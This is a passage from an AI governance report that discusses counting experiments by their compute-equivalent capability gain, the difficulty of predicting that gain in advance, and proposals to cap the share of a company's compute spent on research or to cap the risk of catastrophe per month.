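A regulator could also count what an experiment achieves instead of the compute it uses. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a measure that would suit this purpose, the compute-equivalent gain of an improvement made after pretraining. Suppose that a developer trains a model with C FLOP, improves it with some technique and records its new score on a test. Let C′ be the training compute that the same kind of model would have needed to reach that score without the technique. Then

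Compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C.

One of their cases is Toolformer, which started from GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters trained with 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developers spent about 10^19 FLOP on teaching it to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. On tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, it then did better than GPT-3, which had taken 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train:

(3.1 × 10^23) ÷ (1.5 × 10^22) ≈ 20

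Because Toolformer beat GPT-3, the gain was more than 20-fold. A rule based on effect would treat the fine-tuning as adding about 3 × 10^23 FLOP of training. That is three times the draft treaty's limit on post-training and about 30,000 times the compute the fine-tuning used.

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Some of these methods involve no training. For example, prompting a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on several tests, though each answer took up to ten times as much compute. A limit on training compute would not cover such prompting, but a rule based on effect could.

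Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. If R1-Zero's training improved DeepSeek-V3 by as much, a rule based on effect would count that training as about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at least 200 times the compute it used. Some of the gain comes from letting the model reason for longer before it answers, so a regulator would have to set a fixed answer length before comparing models.

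Counting by effect would also treat s1 and the insecure-code experiment differently. The s1 run would count for far more than its FLOP because it nearly doubled the number of AIME problems the model solved. The insecure-code run would count for little or nothing because it made the model malicious without making it more capable. The training that made Haiku 4.5 more honest would probably count for little too.

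The formula needs the score of the finished model, which nobody has before the experiment. Davidson and colleagues calculated all their gains afterwards from published results. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that AI companies regularly find methods worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. An official who had to approve an experiment in advance could not easily tell which of these to expect.

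A trial on a small model may not show how much a method would help a larger one, because the gain can change with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the better method needs only C ÷ f(C) FLOP to match what the older method achieves with C. If f(C) were 2 at 10^20 FLOP and 10 at 10^24, a trial at the smaller scale would make an important discovery look minor.

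The result also depends on the choice of test. Toolformer's gain was more than 20 in mathematics and more than 7 in question answering, but it showed no significant improvement in translation. For a Google model fine-tuned on scientific papers, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics test and 5 on another. They suspected that some of their highest figures were wrong, partly because the gain becomes huge on any test where extra pretraining hardly helps. A regulator also cannot multiply the gains of several techniques to get their combined gain, because each technique probably helps less when added to others than it does alone.

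An agency could let small runs go ahead and measure the gain, rather than predict it, before anyone used or released the result. Scher and colleagues worry that a dangerous model may already exist by then. This is less of a concern if the agency has tested the starting checkpoint and found it well below the level it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues recommend leaving such a margin and testing models with the best available techniques. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts.

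### Limiting a company's research compute

All these rules apply to one experiment at a time. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead offers four options for controlling how each leading American AI company divides its total compute. It does not discuss small experiments separately, but the terms of each option determine how they would be affected.

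The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which a company could use its chips only to run models for outside customers. This would stop a frontier company from running any of the five experiments in the table, including the probing study, but would not affect a university with its own chips and a public model. The AI Futures Project regards the pause as a stopgap and warns that companies could generate training data in advance and continue to make their models cheaper to run.

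A longer-lasting option sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for improving models. Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the split.

Five per cent of a large company's compute is enough for many small experiments. For a company with 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, that share is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP a second. The company could repeat s1 in a little over two seconds, reach 10^22 FLOP in under an hour and a half, and complete R1-Zero's training in less than a day even on the highest estimate. The quota would restrict the largest training runs, which would give researchers a reason to look for ways to improve existing checkpoints with less compute.

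Barnett's example budget of 10^21 FLOP a month is much tighter. The same company, using its full 5 per cent share, would spend that much in less than nine minutes. The budget would rule out R1-Zero on every estimate but still allow about 200 runs the size of s1 each month. It also stays fixed when a company buys more chips, whereas a percentage share would then allow more research. The AI Futures Project would deal with this growth by regularly measuring the companies' models, for instance with an index that combines many tests, and changing the shares if progress was too fast.

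Publishing the safety research would make it less important to decide which experiments are really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve its models would pay for the compute and then give its competitors the results. That is a sensible deterrent to expensive research, but an experiment like s1 costs very little, and publishing the recipe lets everyone else use it. The auditors would even have to make sure the company published any capabilities progress. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raising it only if the research advances safety without advancing capabilities too much.

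Instead of the shares, a government could restrict which models help with AI research, for example by allowing a company to use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. People could still fine-tune or probe the newest model themselves, because the model would be the subject of the research, not an assistant. The rule could have affected s1 if it had applied to Muennighoff and colleagues, since the Gemini model that wrote their examples was only weeks old. Auditors would have to decide whether a model assists with research when it writes answers for its own reinforcement learning. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

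The option it considers best in principle sets a limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the law might require that chance to stay below 1 per cent a month. They could approve the s1 recipe for an old open model and refuse it for a company's strongest unreleased one, even though both runs used the same compute. If three companies each stayed exactly at the limit for a year, and their risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be

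1 − 0.99^36 ≈ 30 per cent.

The AI Futures Project calls the 1 per cent limit enormously high, but its illustrative figure for the chance of an irreversible AI takeover under unrestricted development is 75 per cent. A more practical objection is that nobody can check such estimates against experience. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project acknowledges these problems and would start with the simpler rules, because an auditor can assess a company's chip use more objectively than the danger of its next experiment.
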